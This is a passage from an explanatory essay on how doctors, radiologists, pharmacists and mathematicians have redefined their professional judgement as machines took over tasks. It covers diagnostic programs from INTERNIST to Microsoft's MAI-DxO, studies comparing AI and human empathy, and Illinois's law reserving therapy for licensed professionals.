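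The argument that people should advise decision makers combines several claims. Forecasters have a capability that machines lack if emergency managers act more wisely after talking to a meteorologist than after reading the same information from a program. If the managers only prefer to hear it from a person, the claim is about preference. Hogsett's "resounding 'no'" to whether AI would replace forecasters was a complementarity claim, since he said that lives would be at greater risk without experts to evaluate the models and explain the danger. An authority claim may also be implicit, because an official who orders an evacuation may need to cite another official's forecast.

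None of this has been scored nearly as extensively as forecasts of temperature or storm tracks. Stuart and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that there was little information on how the public used or understood forecasts. A fair test would give emergency managers the same forecast through a meteorologist and through a program, and compare their decisions. It would also have to deal with the small number of hurricanes. Brooks, a co-author of both the 2006 and the 2022 articles, had once described people who only present the forecast as being out of the forecasting loop.

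## Doctors and radiologists on clinical judgement

Doctors, like forecasters, say that hard cases need human judgement, but their claim is much harder to check. A forecaster finds out within days whether she was right, while a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it. Usually nobody records what a computer would have diagnosed in the same patient, either. So people argued about diagnostic computers for decades with very few measurements of how their accuracy compared with doctors'.

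### Diagnostic computers and the "Greek Oracle"

Some of the first people to work on automating diagnosis thought it could be reduced to logic. *Digital Futures Past* (2019), a historical essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quotes one early view that diagnosis could be "so completely defined that it can be carried out by a machine". Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, at Georgetown and the University of Rochester, used Bayesian logic. A program of this kind starts with how common each disease is, then revises the odds with each symptom, according to how often that symptom occurs in each disease. Others built similar programs for congenital heart disease and acute abdominal pain.

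The best-remembered early forecast came from a physician, William Schwartz. In *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), he predicted that computers would have their main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing" the physician's intellectual functions. He expected this to change how many doctors a country needed, and he warned of psychological, legal and economic problems. He did not say that judgement was beyond a machine. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, later called the article a "clarion call" and recalled that the first expert systems matched human experts on some narrow but difficult tasks.

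At the University of Pittsburgh, the eminent clinician Jack Myers wanted to put his diagnostic skill into a program. He and the computer scientist Harry Pople set out to cover all of internal medicine, as Miller, Pople and Myers describe in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. The program stored a profile of each disease and gave each finding three weights: how often it occurs in that disease, how strongly it suggests that disease, and how much it matters clinically, so that a high fever counted for more than low back pain. It then ranked the diseases by score.

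By the late 1980s practising doctors had gained little from this work, and Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) tried to explain why in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Programs such as MYCIN, which chained together hundreds of if-then rules, became unreliable as they grew, because each new rule could interfere with the old ones in unforeseen ways. The rules also recorded what experts did but not why. Profile-matching programs like INTERNIST coped badly when a disease presented in an unusual way or changed over time, and they could not recognise how one disease alters the signs of another. Newer programs reasoned from causes. If a patient reported losing too little blood to explain her anaemia, such a program would look for a second source of bleeding or flag a possible laboratory error. But these newer programs were too slow to use on the computers of the time.

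Schwartz and his co-authors were writing about halfway between the 1970 article and 2000, the year by which that article had predicted computers would have an entirely new role. They described that role as a powerful extension of the physician's intellect and no longer mentioned replacing it. They still thought the goal was possible by 2000, though not much earlier. In the meantime, they suggested that programs might criticise a doctor's plan, which is far easier than making one.

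Three years later, two of the Pittsburgh researchers, Miller and Masarie (1990), gave up the older ambition more openly. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* partly blamed the systems' limited use on the model that early developers had adopted, in which a baffled doctor enters the facts of the case and waits for the program to give a diagnosis. The Pittsburgh group had already rebuilt INTERNIST as QMR, a reference tool that the doctor controlled, and *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* connects the redesign to their belief that the oracle model should be abandoned.

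This redefinition left the diagnosis to the doctor and had the computer supply lists and reminders, which was fair for the machines of 1990. But the main reason for it was that the programs were not good enough, and they could improve. Doctors were also already losing some diagnostic work to machines. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, pointed out that no single diagnostic program was in widespread use, but that diagnostic systems, many of them simple, were everywhere. The 1987 article mentions programs that interpreted lung-function tests. Few doctors seem to have felt that these programs had taken any of their judgement. This is usual when a profession defines its judgement as whatever machines cannot do.

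### Hinton, the radiologists and the information specialists

Like Schwartz, Geoffrey Hinton expected too much too soon, but he came from outside medicine. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

He had good reason to think this forecast would prove more accurate than the earlier ones. A deep learning system learns from labelled scans, much as the contract software learned to spot break clauses, so it doesn't need an expert like Jack Myers to put his knowledge into numbers. Radiology also looked like the easiest speciality to automate, because its images were already digital and its archives held an expert's reading of each one.

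Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, published a redefinition in the medical journal *JAMA* in the same year. They accepted that software would take over much of the reading of images, and proposed that radiologists and pathologists become "information specialists" who would manage the information the software extracted and interpret it in the light of the patient's condition. They also suggested merging the two specialities. Their redefinition was unusually candid because they gave up what most people would have called the core of the job before software had taken it over.

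Neither forecast has come true so far. According to figures that Deena Mousa collected for the magazine *Works in Progress*, American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and vacancies were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, making radiology the second-best-paid medical speciality. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018, and radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. But radiologists still read the scans, with a few exceptions such as breast screening, where AI has replaced the second reader in some trials.

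Mousa gives several reasons why demand for radiologists grew while machine reading improved. Most of the cleared tools look for one or a few conditions, so a radiologist still has to examine the rest of the image. Many tools do worse in a new hospital than in testing. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software read images without a radiologist. Reading is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders think. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

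That figure limits how much time a reading tool can save. If software cut reading time by a fifth, it would free about 7% of a radiologist's working day (0.2 × 0.36). If the number of scans then grew by 3% a year, reading would take up as much of the day as before after seven or eight years. Faster reading may also lead to more scans, since doctors order more when the results come back in an hour instead of a day. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists got through far more work, but imaging per person rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008 and hospitals did not need fewer radiologists. This growth must stop once patients get every scan that could help them, but that doesn't seem to have happened yet.

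Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about capability, but not of his advice about training. A doctor who started training as a radiologist in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, when radiologists were in short supply. Hinton made the usual mistake in such forecasts, which is to assume that automating a task will automate the whole role.

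Radiologists could make the same mistake in reverse by treating their full employment as strong evidence that reading a scan takes a kind of judgement that machines lack. Their employment largely reflects demand, insurance and the narrowness of the early tools.

### From "augmented intelligence" to five responsibilities

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of physicians in the United States, adopted its first policy on AI at its annual meeting in June 2018. The policy used the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A report to the AMA's board a month earlier had called the term more appropriate in healthcare because it reflected the enhanced capabilities of human decision-making, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. Schwartz had written of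 "augmenting" and "replacing" in the same sentence in 1970. The AMA's term kept only the first word, so anyone who used it had already partly accepted that the machine's role was to assist.

In the American Medical Association's announcement *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld called the human clinician "irreplaceable" and said that combining AI with one could improve care in a way that "outperforms what either can do alone". The second claim can be tested, and on some tasks the evidence has gone against it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, notes that on complex medical reasoning, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI.

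In August 2026 the American Medical Association published a much fuller statement, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It grew out of a meeting that the association held in Washington in May with the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit organisation. Speakers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several health companies took part. The first objective in the agenda, the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026), was to articulate the "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" of physicians. The second was to clarify how judgement, accountability and trust "evolve but remain central". The organisers had therefore decided before the meeting that all three would remain central, and left participants to work out how.

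The published framework names five responsibilities. The word "non-delegable" does not appear in it, and "enduring" does the work alone.

| Responsibility | What physicians are to do | Kind of claim | Could it be shown false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve Trust Through Human Connection | Help patients interpret information, cope with uncertainty and decide | Mostly preference, partly capability | Yes, if patients who know a machine's advice is as good trust it and follow it just as readily |
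| Demonstrate and Promote Clinical Judgment | Weigh evidence and risks against the patient's circumstances and goals, and answer for the decision | Capability, plus authority in the matter of accountability | The capability part, once somebody lists the decisions to score |
| Lead the Evolution of Medical Practice | Help settle which work stays with physicians and which goes to other staff, patients or technology | Authority | No, because it concerns who ought to decide |
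| Steward the Responsible Use of Technology | Evaluate AI in use and step in when it fails a patient | Complementarity and authority | Yes, if physicians' interventions leave patients no better off than the machine alone would |
| Advance the Profession | Train new physicians and keep their expertise independent of the machine | Authority | Not directly, though the reason for it weakens if oversight turns out not to help |

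The second responsibility matters most. The association says that patients will continue to rely on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. A company can be sued but a program can't, so the statement is true of accountability for legal reasons, however good the program becomes. Synthesis and discernment are skills, so the claim that technology alone cannot provide them is a forecast.

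The association assigns generating information and finding patterns to AI, and integrating evidence and navigating uncertainty to physicians. It adds that judgement becomes more important as technology takes on more of the information processing. This forecast is hard to disprove without a list of decisions that count as judgement, because the term comes close to meaning whatever technology doesn't do. The association also says that the five responsibilities provide a stable foundation "regardless of how technology continues to evolve". That is reasonable for duties, since a doctor's duty to be honest doesn't depend on software, but it is odd for skills, which may need to change with technology.

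### A machine that chooses the next question

In most tests of medical AI, the program receives a complete case file and has to give the answer. Doctors could fairly object that this skips the hard part, because much of what they mean by judgement is deciding what to ask next, which test is worth its cost and risk, and when to stop. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tests an AI system on these decisions. The system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), questions the patient, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

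*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the design. The study turned 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into diagnostic exercises. The person or program making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antibiotics have not helped. A separate program, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

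Players often ordered tests that the original doctors never did. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers changed it so that it made up a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

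MAI-DxO consists of one language model playing five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The underlying model, used without the panel, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other things, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and confirmed the answer for $795. An experienced doctor would probably call the panel's approach judgement.

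In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. An earlier version of the study had unfairly barred physicians from using references, for fear that they would find the published cases online. Allowing references raised their score by 14 points but left them 47 points behind MAI-DxO. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

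The comparison still favors the machine in some respects. The 21 physicians in the earlier version were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. The journal picks its cases because they are baffling, so a low score does not reflect badly on the physicians. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team, and a team is clearly the harder test.

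The marking is also a concern, because the program that judged the diagnoses ran on o3, the same OpenAI model as the best version of MAI-DxO in 2025. But when doctors marked a sample of 56 machine diagnoses and 56 human ones themselves, they disagreed with the program on only five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

Simulated cases leave out other things besides specialists. The simulated patient is a file that gives accurate answers in clinical language. Real patients forget things, play down their drinking or mention the important symptom as they leave, and a doctor can see when someone looks ill. The simulation doesn't account for pain, for illness that gets worse while the patient waits for a result, or for what the patient would rather not go through. It also ends at the diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether the patient recovers.

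The 304 journal cases also include no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that excels at difficult cases can still do harm in ordinary practice by flagging healthy people. If 10 of every 1,000 people who visit a clinic are seriously ill, a system that detects 9 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others will give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. More than nine in ten of its warnings will be wrong.

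Some evidence from real patients agrees with the simulation. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model, given emergency patients' medical profiles and histories, made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. The 12-point margin is much smaller than Microsoft's, as one might expect with everyday illness, and here too the model worked from records that someone else had taken.

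### The association's side

The association's best argument is that its framework does not promise that physicians will go on making every diagnosis. The association writes there that the aim is not to preserve every task they perform today, and that technology may safely take over some of the work. Its chief executive, John Whyte, was blunter in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, denying that "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. A frail patient of 85 can learn what she has from a correct diagnosis, but she still has to decide whether to accept an operation that might give her two more years or might leave her in a nursing home. Somebody has to find out what she cares about, and she may not know until she talks it over.

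The association also has a practical case. More and more patients consult AI, largely outside the health system, and arrive with advice no clinician has seen. The American Medical Association's *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, which accompanies the framework, describes delayed care, too few staff and clinicians overloaded with administrative work. Physicians who handed routine work to AI could see more of the patients now waiting. They could also notice when a system is failing a particular patient or group of patients, which a developer looking at averages may miss. To do that, they must be able to reason without the system, so the association wants medical schools to protect independent skill. If AI did weaken doctors' skills, as its critics expect, that would be a reason to train doctors differently as well as to rely on them less.

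The critics put their case in *JAMA* in the same week as the framework. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors, including the technology investor Vinod Khosla, argued that AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also claimed, in a passage quoted by Medical Economics, that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, having humans correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some of this work by 2030. These tasks cover much more of medicine than performing a diagnostic test, and Whyte did not say in reply which of the five belong to the practice of medicine.

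He also asked in reply whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM", meaning a large language model like those behind chatbots. For chest pain, this is probably a claim about capability, though it is phrased as one about preference. He also said of medicine, "It's an art", which may be true but which no trial could disprove.

The association has an interest in the answer, and so does Microsoft, which called its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In its roadmap, the association asks policymakers for rules and payment that support "physician-led care". In Abbott's terms, it is defending its jurisdiction in law and in public opinion while the contest in the workplace continues. The law currently favors the association. The clinical reference service epocrates notes that payment, regulation and liability all still assume a supervising human.

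Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Using real patients would address the objection about simulated ones. Testing the wider claim would also require a third group, in which physicians see the machine's assessment and then decide with the patient what to do, and follow-up long enough to show which patients did best and whether they got the treatment they wanted.

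## Pharmacists on counsel and human contact

For much of the twentieth century, the American pharmacy profession's code of ethics forbade pharmacists to explain to customers what their medicines were for. The profession's leaders now treat that conversation as central to the job. In the years between, factories took over making medicines, the work that had defined pharmacy, and pharmacists turned to counselling patients.

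### Compounding and the rule of silence

Pharmacists used to make most medicines by hand, which is called *compounding*. Following the doctor's prescription, they weighed and mixed the ingredients into pills, ointments or syrups. By the middle of the twentieth century, manufacturers were selling tablets and capsules that needed only counting and a label. Urick and Meggs (2019), in *Towards a Greater Professional Standing*, put the share of American prescriptions that needed some compounding at 75% in the 1920s, 25% in 1950, under 5% by 1960 and 1% by 1970.

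Pharmacists still had work because the same factories produced many new drugs. According to the *Sesquicentennial Symposium* (2002), a record of talks for the American Pharmaceutical Association's 150th anniversary, pharmacists dispensed 400 million outpatient prescriptions in 1950 and 1.5 billion in 1980. On these figures, they compounded about 100 million in 1950 and about 15 million in 1980, if the compounded share was still 1%, as it was in 1970.

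Some pharmacists resisted commercial medicines. Buerki and Vottero's *Ethical Responsibility in Pharmacy Practice* (2002) describes campaigns, starting in 1906, to persuade doctors to prescribe formulas from the official drug handbooks, which a pharmacist would have to make up, instead of commercial versions of the same products. Many others turned to shopkeeping. In the 1920s and 1930s, fewer than 1% of pharmacies made more than half their sales from prescription drugs, and soda fountains benefited from Prohibition.

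In a settlement with doctors, pharmacists had given up advising patients, which might have seemed the obvious replacement for compounding. The historian Gregory Higby, in *American Pharmacy*, traces the dispute between the two professions to the 1840s, when pharmacists began refilling prescriptions without a doctor's permission and treating customers directly, a practice known as counter-prescribing. When pharmacists founded the American Pharmaceutical Association in 1852, one of its aims was to separate pharmacy from the practice of medicine.

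The association's codes of ethics enforced the settlement. Under the 1922 code, a pharmacist "should never discuss the therapeutic effect of a Physician's prescription" with a customer. In 1952 the association repeated the ban and instructed pharmacists to refer such questions to the doctor. Labels often omitted even the name of the drug.

The association dropped the ban in 1969. Its new code put the health and safety of patients first and called on pharmacists to make their knowledge available. Lucinda Maine, who headed the association of pharmacy colleges, called this a "180-degree shift" in Drug Topics' *Specialized training puts pharmacists front and center* (2016). Compounding had almost disappeared by 1969, so the timing fits Abbott's picture of a profession losing one task and claiming another from its neighbour. Status was one motive, but patients taking the new drugs at home also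 needed somebody to explain them, because the drugs were stronger and more likely to interact with each other.

### From clinical pharmacy to pharmaceutical care

A few pharmacists had already begun to work this way. In 1960 Eugene White, tired of selling lawn seed and paint, removed the soda fountain from his pharmacy, added a semi-private consultation area, and kept records of each family's prescriptions. Later in the decade, pharmacists at the University of California, San Francisco, set up a small pharmacy on a hospital ward, where they prepared individual doses and answered clinical questions. Experiments like these grew into *clinical pharmacy*, a movement that gave pharmacists a part in choosing and monitoring treatment. Its supporters called dispensing a "temporary obfuscation" of the profession's real purpose.

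The fullest redefinition was *pharmaceutical care*, which two pharmacy professors, Charles Hepler and Linda Strand, presented at a conference in 1989 and published widely the following year. Pharmacists would take responsibility for the results of drug treatment, which Hepler and Strand listed as curing a disease, relieving its symptoms, slowing it or preventing it. They argued that badly managed medicines caused a great deal of illness and death, and that pharmacists could prevent much of it by working out a treatment plan with the patient and the doctor and following it up.

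This professional redefinition is unusually easy to test, because researchers can compare hospital admissions or blood pressure between patients who have such a pharmacist and patients who don't. The claim was about what pharmacists could add to a system in which often nobody was doing this work, and it did not depend on machines being unable to do it.

### What the new role won, and who paid for it

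The profession got the longer training it wanted. The degree went from four years to five around 1960. In 1989 the body that accredits pharmacy schools announced that it intended to require a six-year doctorate, the PharmD, and the change was complete by 2005.

New legal duties and powers followed. In 1990 Congress required pharmacists to offer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, the counselling that the 1952 code had prohibited. Vaccination was the clearest success. Pharmacy organisations began training their members to vaccinate in the mid-1990s, and by the end of the 2000s every state allowed pharmacists to do so in some form. In the winter of 2014–15, more than 22% of the Americans who had a flu vaccine got it at a pharmacy or shop. Urick and Meggs cite research suggesting that pharmacists increased the total number of people vaccinated rather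 than just taking patients from doctors.

The daily work changed much less. In a 2009 survey, community pharmacists spent 70–78% of their time dispensing and 8–11% on patient care. Five years later they still spent more than two-thirds of their time dispensing and about an hour a day on patient care. In 2010 Hepler himself called the idea of pharmacy as a clinical profession a "dream deferred".

Money explains much of this. Pharmacies earned their income by selling medicines, and a long conversation at the counter delayed the next sale. From 2003 Congress required private drug plans under Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to offer reviews of patients' medicines. But it let people other than pharmacists carry them out, and many plans looked for the cheapest way to comply. One of the largest companies that arranged such work processed 2.4 million claims in 2016 for 50,000 active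 pharmacists, an average of 48 each. Bills to let pharmacists charge Medicare directly for more services failed in two successive Congresses.

Patients had not fully adopted the new definition either. They still regarded dispensing as the most valuable thing pharmacists did.

### The new work meets the computer

Detecting drug interactions was one of the first tasks pharmacists took up in place of compounding. They first listed each patient's medicines on a card and looked for dangerous combinations. Buerki and Vottero say that this seemed a promising new professional function and soon became a standard that courts expected pharmacists to meet. Computers arrived in the 1970s and could do the searching, needing only the patient's list and a table of drugs that should not be combined. Within a generation, pharmacists had lost part of the work that had replaced compounding. They then had to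 decide which warnings mattered for a particular patient, and many lacked the training for it.

Machines also took on more of the dispensing. In 2002 Buerki and Vottero reported that robots and better software could free pharmacists to counsel patients, but that pharmacies too often failed to make even the offer of counselling that the law required. Walgreens, one of the largest American chains, has since moved part of its stores' dispensing to central sites where robots fill the bottles, again with the promise of more time for patients. There is some reason to doubt that promise, because the number of prescriptions doubled to 3 billion between 1980 and 2000, and any time that technology saved could easily go into filling them.

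Language models can do more of the redefined job than interaction checkers could. A chatbot can explain what a medicine is for, check a list of medicines for duplicates and doubtful doses, and answer a worried patient's follow-up questions, though how well it does so depends partly on whether the patient gives it the full list. In *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025), 89 psychiatric patients in Croatia and Bosnia put questions about their illness and medicines to psychiatrists, pharmacists, ChatGPT and a Croatian chatbot. They were most satisfied with the psychiatrists, who scored 4.51 out of 5 on medicines, and next with the pharmacists. But the patients asked their questions in October 2023, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

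The relationship may remain a reason to see a pharmacist even if the information no longer is. The American Pharmacists Association's current *Code of Ethics* describes a covenant between patient and pharmacist, and the American Medical Association's "human connection" responsibility makes a similar appeal for doctors. Both appeals depend on patients finding something in a person that they don't find in a machine, or at least wanting a person anyway.

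### Whose words seem kinder

In 2019 the Topol Review, commissioned by the British government to plan the health service's use of technology, listed empathy and compassion among the essential human skills that AI could not replicate. This is a claim about what AI can do, and studies of written exchanges have mostly contradicted it. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies that compared the two on empathy, using questions from real patients. In 13 of them, raters judged the AI's replies significantly more empathic. The average advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale.

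These studies have weaknesses. They compared only text, which leaves out tone of voice and eye contact. Most of the raters were clinicians, students or stand-ins for the patient rather than the people who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used improvised measures of empathy, and four took their human replies from Reddit, where doctors answer strangers unpaid.

But the result held when Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI replies with those of trained crisis responders. Raters still thought the AI more compassionate, and in a further experiment they did so when they knew which replies were the AI's.

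However, knowing the source of a reply changes how people rate its empathy. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its stated source. Each of 1,454 people read one patient's question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. Some replies had false source labels.

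| Who really wrote the reply | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it | Readers believed a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The chatbot's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians', whichever label they carried. Labeling a reply as a physician's raised its score by about 0.3 points, whoever had written it. With honest labels, the chatbot still scored higher, 3.30 to 2.58. When trained coders read the replies without knowing who wrote them, the largest difference was in how rushed the writers seemed. Physicians scored 2.42 for this on a three-point scale, and the chatbot 1.11. A pharmacist with a queue at the counter is similarly rushed.

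Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, studied the label more closely in nine experiments with 6,282 people. Participants described something emotional that had happened to them and received a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants who thought theirs came from a person found it more empathic and supportive. Even a suspicion that the person had used AI lowered the rating. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* adds that the label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that showed understanding of the participant's feelings. It mattered for replies that claimed to share those feelings or to care, which many people evidently don't believe a machine can do.

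### What people choose

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI reply, with truthful labels and no difference in price or delay. Across four studies, they chose the human 57–62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study and by about 0.2 when the human replies were hand-picked for quality. The pattern held in the last study, where participants wrote about their own lives and received replies written for them.

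Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, where between 63% and 76% of participants preferred to discuss an emotional experience with an AI rather than with another person. The results probably differ because Wenger's participants would read a single reply, while Shi's expected a live conversation with a stranger, and those who chose the AI mostly thought a stranger would judge them more. Neither experiment let participants choose a friend, or a pharmacist they had known for years.

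Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a human or an AI, regardless of which they had asked for. The AI was rated higher than the human only by people who had wanted an AI. Five minutes of conversation also changed what people wanted next, with 70% of those who had talked to the AI choosing an AI for the future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

A longer study with OpenAI tested whether such shifts last. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those who discussed personal topics, the share who would take a personal matter to an AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share who would take it to a human fell from 83% to 72%. Participants who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed. The preference for people therefore seems to come partly from unfamiliarity with AI, like the nervousness of the lift passengers, although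 most participants in the personal group would still take a personal matter to a human.

Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI reply or a delayed human one, and many chose to wait. According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, some were willing to wait for days or weeks. Most expected a person to understand or care more, which is partly a belief about ability. But some would wait just to have a human read their story, even without a reply, and better wording from a chatbot could not satisfy that wish.

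In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients facing surgery also preferred, on average, worse information from a doctor to better information from an AI with no doctor present. Those who had just used a chatbot during their own consultation had the same preference. This is close to the pure preference claim, but the choice was hypothetical, and a doctor who gives poorer information may still seem safer to someone about to have an operation.

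Money appears to matter more. Researchers often measure this with a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose between hypothetical services with different features, without paying for any of them, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters. In *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, Chinese patients preferred physician-led care to AI alone, but cost had the largest effect, and even 25 yuan (about $3.50) put many of them off. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of such experiments, reports that people would generally pay most for accuracy and other aspects of performance.

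It is also unclear whether liking an adviser changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who had a conversation knew whether they were talking to an AI or a person. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. Pharmacists would want to know whether patients take their medicines as directed, which ratings of warmth don't measure.

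### Therapy reserved by law

Some American states no longer leave patients to decide whether to use AI for therapy. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, under which only licensed professionals may offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Two months earlier, Nevada had barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care.

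These laws turn a view about human contact into an authority claim, but they are poor evidence that the public shares it. If nearly everybody insisted on a human therapist, there would be little for the law to prevent. In research that Shi and colleagues cite, about a quarter of people report already using AI for emotional support. When Illinois's licensing department announced the law, it spoke of protecting both patients from unqualified products and the jobs of the state's therapists. The safety argument depends on how AI therapy compares with the care people would otherwise get, which for many is none, while the jobs argument would apply even if the AI were better.

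England has taken the opposite approach to Illinois. The maker of Wysa, a chatbot it describes as a digital therapist, says the chatbot has served more than 117,000 patients in 31 of the health service's talking-therapy programmes. The Illinois law applies to services offered as therapy and exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. It probably doesn't cover a person's conversation with a general-purpose chatbot about her divorce, even if a therapist would have had much the same conversation with her.

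## Mathematicians and programmers on choosing problems and judging answers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a *computer* was usually a person who calculated for a living. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of making a huge set of logarithm tables into three tiers. A few eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight calculators turned these into worksheets, and sixty to eighty people filled in the sheets using little more than addition and subtraction.

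Machines first took over calculation, the lowest tier of mathematical work. During the Second World War the US Army employed women as "computers" at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate shell trajectories, each of which took about 20 hours with a desk calculator. ENIAC, the electronic machine the university built for the Army, took about 30 seconds. The Army chose six of the women to program it, and they were among the first programmers.

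In a 1928 lecture published as *Mathematical Proof*, the mathematician G. H. Hardy imagined a set of mechanical rules that could settle every mathematical question. He was glad that none existed, because if one did, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no such set of rules can exist. Their result rules out a single procedure for settling every statement, but a machine could still prove the particular theorems that mathematicians want.

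In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing divided the people around a computer into masters, who write its instructions, and servants, who feed it cards. He thought the machine would replace both, the masters as soon as any of their techniques became routine. He added that the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish". Jamous and Peloille made much the same point about indetermination more than twenty years later.

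### From calculating to proving

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, shows why proof became the human part of mathematics. It states that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. If true, it limits how much the count of prime numbers can differ from a smooth estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

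Riemann calculated the first few nontrivial zeros of the zeta function by hand. Turing calculated about a thousand on a computer in Manchester in 1950, and later programs checked trillions. All of them lie on the critical line, as Riemann conjectured, but there are infinitely many zeros, so someone still has to find an argument that covers them all.

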